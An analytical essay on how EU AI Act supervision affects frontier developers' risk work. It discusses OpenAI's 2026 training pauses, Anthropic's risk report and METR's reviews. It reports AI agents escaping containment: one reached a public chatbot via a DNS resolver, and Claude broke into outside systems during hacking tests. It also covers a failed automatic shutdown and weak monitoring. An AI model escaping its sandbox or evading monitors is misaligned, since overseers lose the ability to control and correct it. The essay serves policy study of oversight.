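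US government testing started before either law. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Much of that work concerns national security, particularly hacking and weapons. The US government is also more likely than the AI Office to influence how developers assess nuclear weapons risks. OpenAI argues that researchers cannot fully study nuclear weapons without classified information, which the AI Office cannot supply.

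In 2025, OpenAI listed the US government and its partners among those whose feedback it might use in assessing risks, and in 2026 it added the European Commission to the list. This shows that OpenAI expects to hear from the Commission, but not that it has changed any test as a result.

### OpenAI's changes after the summer incidents

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI did change its priorities, at considerable cost:

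| Date | Change | Reason that OpenAI gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late July | Two-week pause in parts of training | Work on security after the Hugging Face break-in |
| 7 August | More safety testing of Astra, an unreleased model, and a halt to internal work that did not meet stricter security rules | Possible "critical" hacking ability |
| 18 August | More monitoring, better isolated test environments, and a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework | The break-in, Astra and rapid research progress |
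| 25 September | Second training pause announced | Another escape on 20 September |
| 28 September | Early guidelines for "safety cases" | A "new era" in AI development |

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the August measures add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. OpenAI also kept on hold its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company shifted resources towards safety.

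In its 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the changes to the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. It added that rapid progress in its own research had made the work more urgent. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Forlini's account of the briefing mentions no regulator.

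Under its own April 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified good enough safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow work on Astra, as the framework required. This was less than a halt, but OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra's capabilities were critical. It reached that conclusion on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), making Astra the first model it had placed at that level.

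The OpenAI framework that dropped persuasion also led the company to slow down a valuable model. This is good evidence that a company's own framework can affect its decisions. The Code is hard to credit for the slowdown, though, because OpenAI adopted the rule before the Code was final.

OpenAI paused training the second time because an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot during a search task. The agent did this through a DNS resolver, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI said it would not resume training until it had confirmed the fix and testers had attacked the system again.

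The incident also tested the August rules, which OpenAI had announced a month earlier. Staff were supposed to stop a run if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert came within 15 minutes and somebody acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

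According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, the pause ended on 1 October. The company now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The safety cases look most like something the EU might have inspired. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable, which is close to what a Model Report has to contain. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. That is much earlier than a Model Report is due.

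OpenAI cites aviation and nuclear power as models for this and calls full safety cases an aspiration. The failures of the summer are enough to explain the approach. The format may also have been familiar to people who had spent a year writing justifications for the AI Office, but that is a guess.

### How much of this the EU could have caused

A company may have reasons it doesn't give in public. OpenAI has an interest in presenting a pause as its own responsible choice, and its lawyers are unlikely to advise it to say that it feared a fine. The Commission's powers began on 2 August, 16 days before the main announcement. A company has more to lose from an escaped model if a regulator can punish the company for it, so the EU rules could have strengthened OpenAI's response even if nobody there mentioned them.

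The timing only partly supports this. OpenAI began its first pause in late July, before the powers took effect, although it knew the date was coming. The measures also closely match the technical failures, which OpenAI would have needed to fix under any law.

Anthropic had the same EU duties as OpenAI, and its models had also broken into other companies' systems, but it did not respond with a similar pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevent the behaviour that might make a pause necessary. If the EU rules had been the main cause of OpenAI's pause, Anthropic would probably have felt more of the same pressure. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's incident was larger and Anthropic had no equivalent of Astra, but those differences explain OpenAI's pause better than the AI Act does.

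OpenAI also faced plenty of pressure from the United States. By 10 August, lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Congressman Ted Lieu's website. TechSpot also mentions a Senate investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Even if fear of governments did affect OpenAI, the Commission was only one of several sources of government pressure.

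A later OpenAI policy paper supports the same conclusion. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, cites the company's investigations of the Hugging Face incident and other misbehaviour to show why the whole industry needs stronger standards.

Supervision may have had more influence on what OpenAI wrote down afterwards. The November account appeared while the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their practices, and a company preparing an answer has a good reason to put the changes in one document. Most of the changes were weeks or months old by then.

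OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which came out on 16 September with six reports on worrying model behaviour, presents a similar difficulty. OpenAI calls the reporting voluntary. That is probably true of the public reports, but the company also has a legal duty to tell the AI Office about serious incidents. Once staff have investigated an incident for a regulator, publishing a version of the findings takes less work.

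### What only insiders or the AI Office could know

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how many people or how much computing power they assign to each risk, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's exploratory work on manipulation involves ten researchers or one working half-time. The phrase "shifted resources towards safety" is also too vague to show which teams gave up the resources or for how long.

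The AI Office can see more, so it could compare a company's Model Reports from late 2025 and late 2026 and count the manipulation tests in each. It could also check the full Frameworks for missing tiers and formally request budgets or staff numbers.

Even if the number of tests rose from none to six, the Office would not know whether the Code was the cause, because researchers might have planned the tests before it existed. Company insiders could check the planning documents. For OpenAI, the most useful one would be a staffing plan from spring 2025, after the company dropped persuasion but before it signed the Code. If that plan assigned nobody to test for manipulation and the 2026 plan assigned several people to do so to meet EU requirements, the EU rules would have changed the work.

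## Whether reporting diverts or distorts risk work

Supervision could also make a risk team's work worse. Writing reports takes time from research, and a team may neglect risks that the regulator has not named. Lawyers may edit findings until they are vague, and a regulator that talks to the same few companies every week may start to see the risks as they do. The AI Office has not supervised developers for long enough to show whether these problems occur, so some of the best evidence comes from the supervision of banks and online platforms.

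### Time spent on reports

The complaint about time appears most plainly in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a two-page submission on a draft of the Code. The submission names no author, but *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in Germany's lobbying register (Lobbyregister), shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the federal economics ministry on 10 February 2025.

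The draft was twice as long as the previous one, according to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*. Microsoft objected to requiring companies to report every six months on whether they had followed their Frameworks and whether the Frameworks were still adequate. It argued that this would "divert AI safety engineering and research resources towards producing redundant documentation". The argument depends on safety staff being scarce, on their writing the reports themselves, and on scheduled reports often containing nothing new. Microsoft wanted updates only after major shifts in a model's risks.

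All three assumptions are plausible. But Microsoft gave no figures, so readers can't tell whether it expected its safety staff to lose 1% of their time or 20%.

In April 2025 Microsoft sent the ministry a longer paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. In it, Microsoft objected to a separate assessment of each model four weeks after a company notified the Commission. Training would usually still be under way, so the company would be describing risks it could not yet measure. That is a good objection, because such a report would take up researchers' time and might mislead the regulator.

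The final Code came out in July 2025. It met some of Microsoft's requests:

| What Microsoft wanted | What the final Code requires |
| --- | --- |
| No six-monthly reports on following the Framework and its adequacy | A review of the Framework every 12 months, or sooner if needed, and six-monthly Model Report updates for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| No fixed percentage of engineering hours | "Appropriate" staff, money and computing power |
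| No separate assessment of each model four weeks after notification | A confirmed Framework by that date |
| Voluntary external evaluation | External evaluation, with exceptions |
| No reporting of near misses | Data on near misses connected to a serious incident, in the report on that incident |
| Harmful manipulation off the list of main risks | Harmful manipulation on the list |

Microsoft got more of what it wanted on the timing and form of reports than on what companies have to assess. There is no proof that its papers caused the changes. Henry Papadatos, who commented on the drafts, writes in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that more than 1,400 stakeholders gave input. Others had made similar complaints. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve digital associations found the third draft's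 reporting duties too cumbersome.

Complaints continued after the changes. The German industry association Bitkom, in *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), called the final Code simpler than the first drafts but still warned of a heavy bureaucratic burden. Google, in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, expressed concern about steps that slow approvals.

The best reply is that a company can reuse most of the work. Under the Code's proportionality principle, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, reports should be as detailed as the risk warrants, and companies need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. A Model Report can refer to information the AI Office already has. The company can also leave its decision records where they are and gather them only when the Office asks. A team that has already tested a model for its system card has therefore done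 much of the work for the Model Report.

Suppose a team of 20 people prepares three Model Reports and one update a year, and each document takes four people three weeks of writing on top of the testing. The writing would take 48 of the team's roughly 900 person-weeks, or about 5%. These numbers are invented to show the rough scale, and the work may not be spread evenly. If only two people on the team understand virology, they have to write the biology chapter every time, and they may lose much more than 5% of their year.

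AI can now draft much of such a report. This saves time for the developer but not for the AI Office staff who have to read it, and reports may get longer because they are easier to write.

Preparing documents for an outsider can also improve the safety work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases where Claude might have reached the internet, and found the three break-ins that it disclosed that month. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026.

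Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other case as serious. It was preparing the material for METR rather than the AI Office, but a request from the Office could have had the same effect. If Anthropic had only wanted to save researchers' time, it would have skipped the exercise that exposed the gap.

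Research on banks suggests that closer supervision can reduce risk without doing much harm to the business. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) relies on how the US Federal Reserve supervises banks. It does so through 12 regional districts, and supervisors pay extra attention to the largest banks in their own. A medium-sized bank therefore gets more attention in a district with few big banks than it would in New York.

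The researchers confirmed this with records of how supervisors spent their time. They then compared banks near the top of their district's size ranking with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. The banks that got more supervisory attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, and suffered less in downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or make lower profits.

The comparison with AI is weak in two ways. Bank supervisors examine the loans themselves, while the AI Office mostly reads what companies write, so the study is better evidence about inspections than about reports. It also measured the burden of supervision by growth and profit, and an AI developer could grow just as fast while its few biosecurity researchers spent months on paperwork.

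### Risks outside the regulator's list

A risk team with limited time has good reason to start with the four risks the Code names, because each requires measurable tiers and a written justification that the AI Office can question. For any other risk, somebody inside the company must first argue that it deserves attention.

Microsoft similarly argued that detailed requirements could lock in current ways of assessing risk and give companies less reason to invent better ones, such as automated tools for attacking their own models. This is a real danger because the tests change every few months, although the final Code lets companies use other methods if they can show equal or better results.

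At first, however, the Code's list of risks was broader than the companies' own. Papadatos found in July 2025 that no company's framework covered all four of the Code's risks comprehensively. Anthropic's had no rules on manipulation and incomplete ones on hacking, and Meta's left out loss of control. Papadatos is not a neutral observer of the Code, but anyone could check these gaps in the published documents. Adding the missing subjects would have widened Anthropic's risk work. For some companies, though, the Code may have changed what they wrote about manipulation more than what they tested.

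The list is more likely to narrow the work later, if it stays the same while AI changes. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter foresaw this and asked the Commission for regular reviews, which it has promised, and for emergency updates in very rare cases.

A team that follows the Code properly cannot just work through the four named risks, because the Code also requires companies to look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. Its examples include mental health, concentration of power and animal welfare. Tests must also include an open-ended part, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour.

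Risk teams have an incentive not to search hard for systemic risks beyond the four already specified. A team that identifies a fifth has to analyse it, set criteria for accepting it and defend the result to the AI Office, while a team that looks briefly and finds nothing has no further work to do. To challenge that finding, the Office would need its own idea of what the company might have missed.

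Anthropic, at least, has not let the Code's list dictate what it writes for the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published a year after the EU duties began, is an assessment under the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy. According to a LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it runs to 186 pages and covers three threats:

- misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend
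- AI that automates AI research and development
- chemical and biological weapons

The Code also lists hacking and manipulation, which are not among these three threats. Automated research is one of the three, but the Code treats it mainly as a possible source of loss of control. The confidential Model Reports may follow the Code's list much more closely. Still, the company was clearly doing a lot of work on a threat that the Code does not treat as a separate risk.

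The summer's incidents exposed a different problem, because the tests themselves caused the harm. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left Claude connected. Hacking is one of the Code's four risks, so a team could still have reported it as properly tested. Requiring more hacking tests creates more chances for this mistake. The Commission has since asked developers about their test environments, so it can update its questions, though only after something has gone wrong.

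### What platforms wrote in their risk assessments

The Digital Services Act similarly combines a list with an open question. The largest online platforms and search engines must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including illegal content and effects on elections, fundamental rights, public health and children. They must also consider how the design of their services, including the system that recommends posts, contributes to those risks.

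Platforms published most of their first reports in late 2024. In March 2025, a coalition of European non-profits, the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, published an initial analysis of them. It found that the platforms wrote mainly about harmful content that users post and too little about harm from the platforms' own design. They also gave little data showing that their safeguards worked, and little sign that they had consulted the people affected.

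This was campaigners' critical reading of the platforms' documents, so it shows what the platforms wrote rather than what their staff did. But if the coalition is right, the platforms wrote about what they already had departments for and neglected design, even though the law specifically mentions it. An AI developer with ten people testing for biological weapons and nobody studying manipulation could be tempted to do the same. In that case, a follow-up question about the thin chapter on manipulation would do more good than a more detailed list of risks.

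An AI developer has to judge a new model before anybody has used it, whereas a platform's recommendation system has usually been running for years and its harms happen in public, where researchers can look for them. The public can also read the platforms' reports, with some redactions, but only the AI Office sees a full Model Report. A coalition of non-profits therefore could not do the same exercise for AI, and in most cases the AI Office is the only outside reader who can spot a thin chapter.

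### Lawyers and candid records

Legal review can also make a risk report less useful. The AI Office can fine a company over a false statement, so lawyers will want to read it first, and they are likely to remove anything that sounds like an admission. Researchers may then learn to keep their doubts out of emails and test notes, because the Office can ask for those too.

Companies have little reason to raise this objection in public, since they would be admitting that their own reports are not fully frank. Microsoft came fairly close in its April 2025 paper to the German ministry, which argued against having to report near misses because the term was unclear and companies should concentrate on confirmed incidents. Those are fair points, but a cautious lawyer would also prefer not to have near misses on file.

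Suppose a researcher writes, "The model refused half as many weapons questions as the last version, and we don't know why," and legal review changes this to "Refusal behaviour varied between versions." The revised sentence is true but much less useful, because it omits that refusals fell by half and that the cause is unknown.

The threat of a fine for misleading the AI Office, which is the usual reply to this concern, works well against false statements but less well against vague ones. Article 101 covers "incomplete" information, so the edited sentence could be a problem in an answer to a formal request about refusals, but it would probably pass in a Model Report that nobody questions. Papadatos also doubts that the fines are large enough to deter companies, because many frontier developers already spend far more than they earn.

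The Code has some better protections. It states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also lets a company write that it does not yet have certain information, which is safer for everybody than guessing. Because the company must attach random samples from its tests, an official could notice the missing refusals even if the sentence about them is useless.

The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August. Anthropic's report from the same month is evidence that the threat of fines does not always stop a company from disclosing problems. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the report revealed alarming things the company did not have to disclose. He discusses, among other subjects, unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run in which Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned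 behaviour.

One report from one company does not settle whether reporting diverts or distorts risk work. Anthropic wrote the report under its own policy, and it may be unusual in seeing openness as part of its reputation. It is also impossible to count the doubts that researchers stopped writing down.

A banking study gives some reason to think that a strict supervisor can make reports more honest. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors examine in turn, on a timetable set by law. The researchers could compare the same bank under each supervisor, which separated the supervisor's effect from the bank's own condition. Banks reported worse loans and lower profits under federal supervisors, who were tougher. The loans had presumably not deteriorated just because a federal examiner was due, so the banks probably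 described them less generously.

A bank examiner can see from a loan file that the borrower has stopped paying. No comparable record shows whether a model is hiding an ability, and two honest researchers may interpret the same test differently. Strict supervision may therefore do less to encourage candour among AI developers than among banks, unless the AI Office examines test records as well as conclusions.

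### A regulator that shares the companies' view

Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. This can happen without corruption. An official who hears every week from capable, friendly engineers that a test is impractical may come to believe it, particularly if nobody else at those meetings knows enough to disagree.

The AI Office is open to this kind of influence. The chairs of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties, so the same people will deal with each other constantly. The chairs also warned in July 2025 that scanning the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" at the Office, because the staff were always working to urgent deadlines. They proposed a foresight unit to do this work. Without one, the Office would probably learn about many new developments from the companies that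 made them.

Hiring creates a similar difficulty. The chairs wanted the Commission to recruit as the UK's AI Security Institute does, by paying much more and travelling to California to find people. The UK institute has hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Office needs people with that experience, but some of them will bring their old employers' assumptions or hope to go back.

The evidence of regulatory capture is mixed so far. The Office's acceptance of marginal-risk clauses, which the Code does not provide for, looks like a concession to the companies. But the companies failed to get manipulation removed from the list or to make external evaluation voluntary. The Commission also sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands despite its close contact with them, when a captured regulator would more likely have accepted the documents they had already volunteered.

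The study of American banks also found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, although both applied the same rules to the same banks. More banks failed in states where the local supervisors were more lenient relative to the federal ones.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the gap arose partly because state supervisors gave more weight to the local economy and partly because resources differed. They found no support for the popular suspicion that supervisors go easy on banks in the hope of a job there.

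If the same is true in Brussels, a ban on staff moving between the Office and the companies would matter less than a bigger budget and some distance from economic policy. When Google signed the Code, it wrote that AI could add 8%, or €1.4 trillion a year, to the European economy by 2034, and that rules which slow approvals could put some of this at risk. Officials who want Europe to have the newest models may find that argument hard to ignore when judging a safety case.

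The comparison has limits. A state supervisor protects banks that lend to local people, while most of the companies the AI Office supervises are American, and European politicians may be less protective of them. More importantly, the researchers could detect leniency only because two supervisors took turns at the same bank. The AI Office publishes no grades, and no other supervisor examines the same Model Reports, so outsiders would have nothing to compare it with if it became too lenient.

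Independent experts are the main remedy. The Scientific Panel can send the Office alerts. The Code requires companies to give outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, unless a model counts as "similarly safe or safer". The evaluators must also get the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate if they publish their findings, and normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. These terms matter because an evaluator who depends on the company's permission can also be captured.

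### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

Criticism from METR, an outside expert reviewer, apparently led Anthropic to improve the argument in one of its reports after one round of comments. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined a section of the company's February report on whether a model as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review based on changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

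The August report makes its case on misalignment in a series of numbered claims. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in several of the remaining cases. A reader can therefore accept the conclusion but disagree about which claims support it.

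In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

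A model's risk may be low because its safeguards are good or because its abilities are limited. Good safeguards may also keep a more capable model safe, but an argument based on limited ability gets weaker with every release. A regulator that read only the conclusion wouldn't know which reason applied.

The reviewers had the internal version of Anthropic's report. Examples that the company left out of the public version convinced them that its monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

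The three reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal report, the only inside information they had. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it made no cuts, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. With one unredacted document, the reviewers had found a weakness that the public version obscured. The AI Office's safety unit is small, but it could manage a review like this.

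METR got much deeper access for two documents that it published on 5 November:

| METR document | What METR could use | What it concluded | What the public could not see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | The internal report only | Risk probably low, mainly because of limited abilities | Examples that made the monitoring look weaker |
| Review of the automated research section, 5 November | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold | Anthropic's redactions, with descriptions of the important ones |
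| Assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, 5 November | High access to non-public data | High-level conclusions about risk, which METR could share freely | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought that those models might already have reached the threshold Anthropic had chosen as an early warning. The finding about the threshold is the most important for a supervisor. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. A company may have excellent reasons to revise a threshold, but an outside check is worth having when the same company sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it.

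The public can check this work only in part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could undermine safety, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they cannot see.

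METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redactions. It also described, in general terms, the important evidence it could not discuss. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Full disclosure would therefore not have settled every disagreement, but it would have let more people take part.

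None of these documents is a Model Report, and METR's reviews do not show what Anthropic has told the AI Office. The Code's 30-day limit on delaying publication would not have helped METR with the October review, because the limit applies to evaluators who test a released model, and METR was reviewing a document. The Office is in a stronger position than METR, because Anthropic can cut almost nothing from the Model Report it sends the Office.
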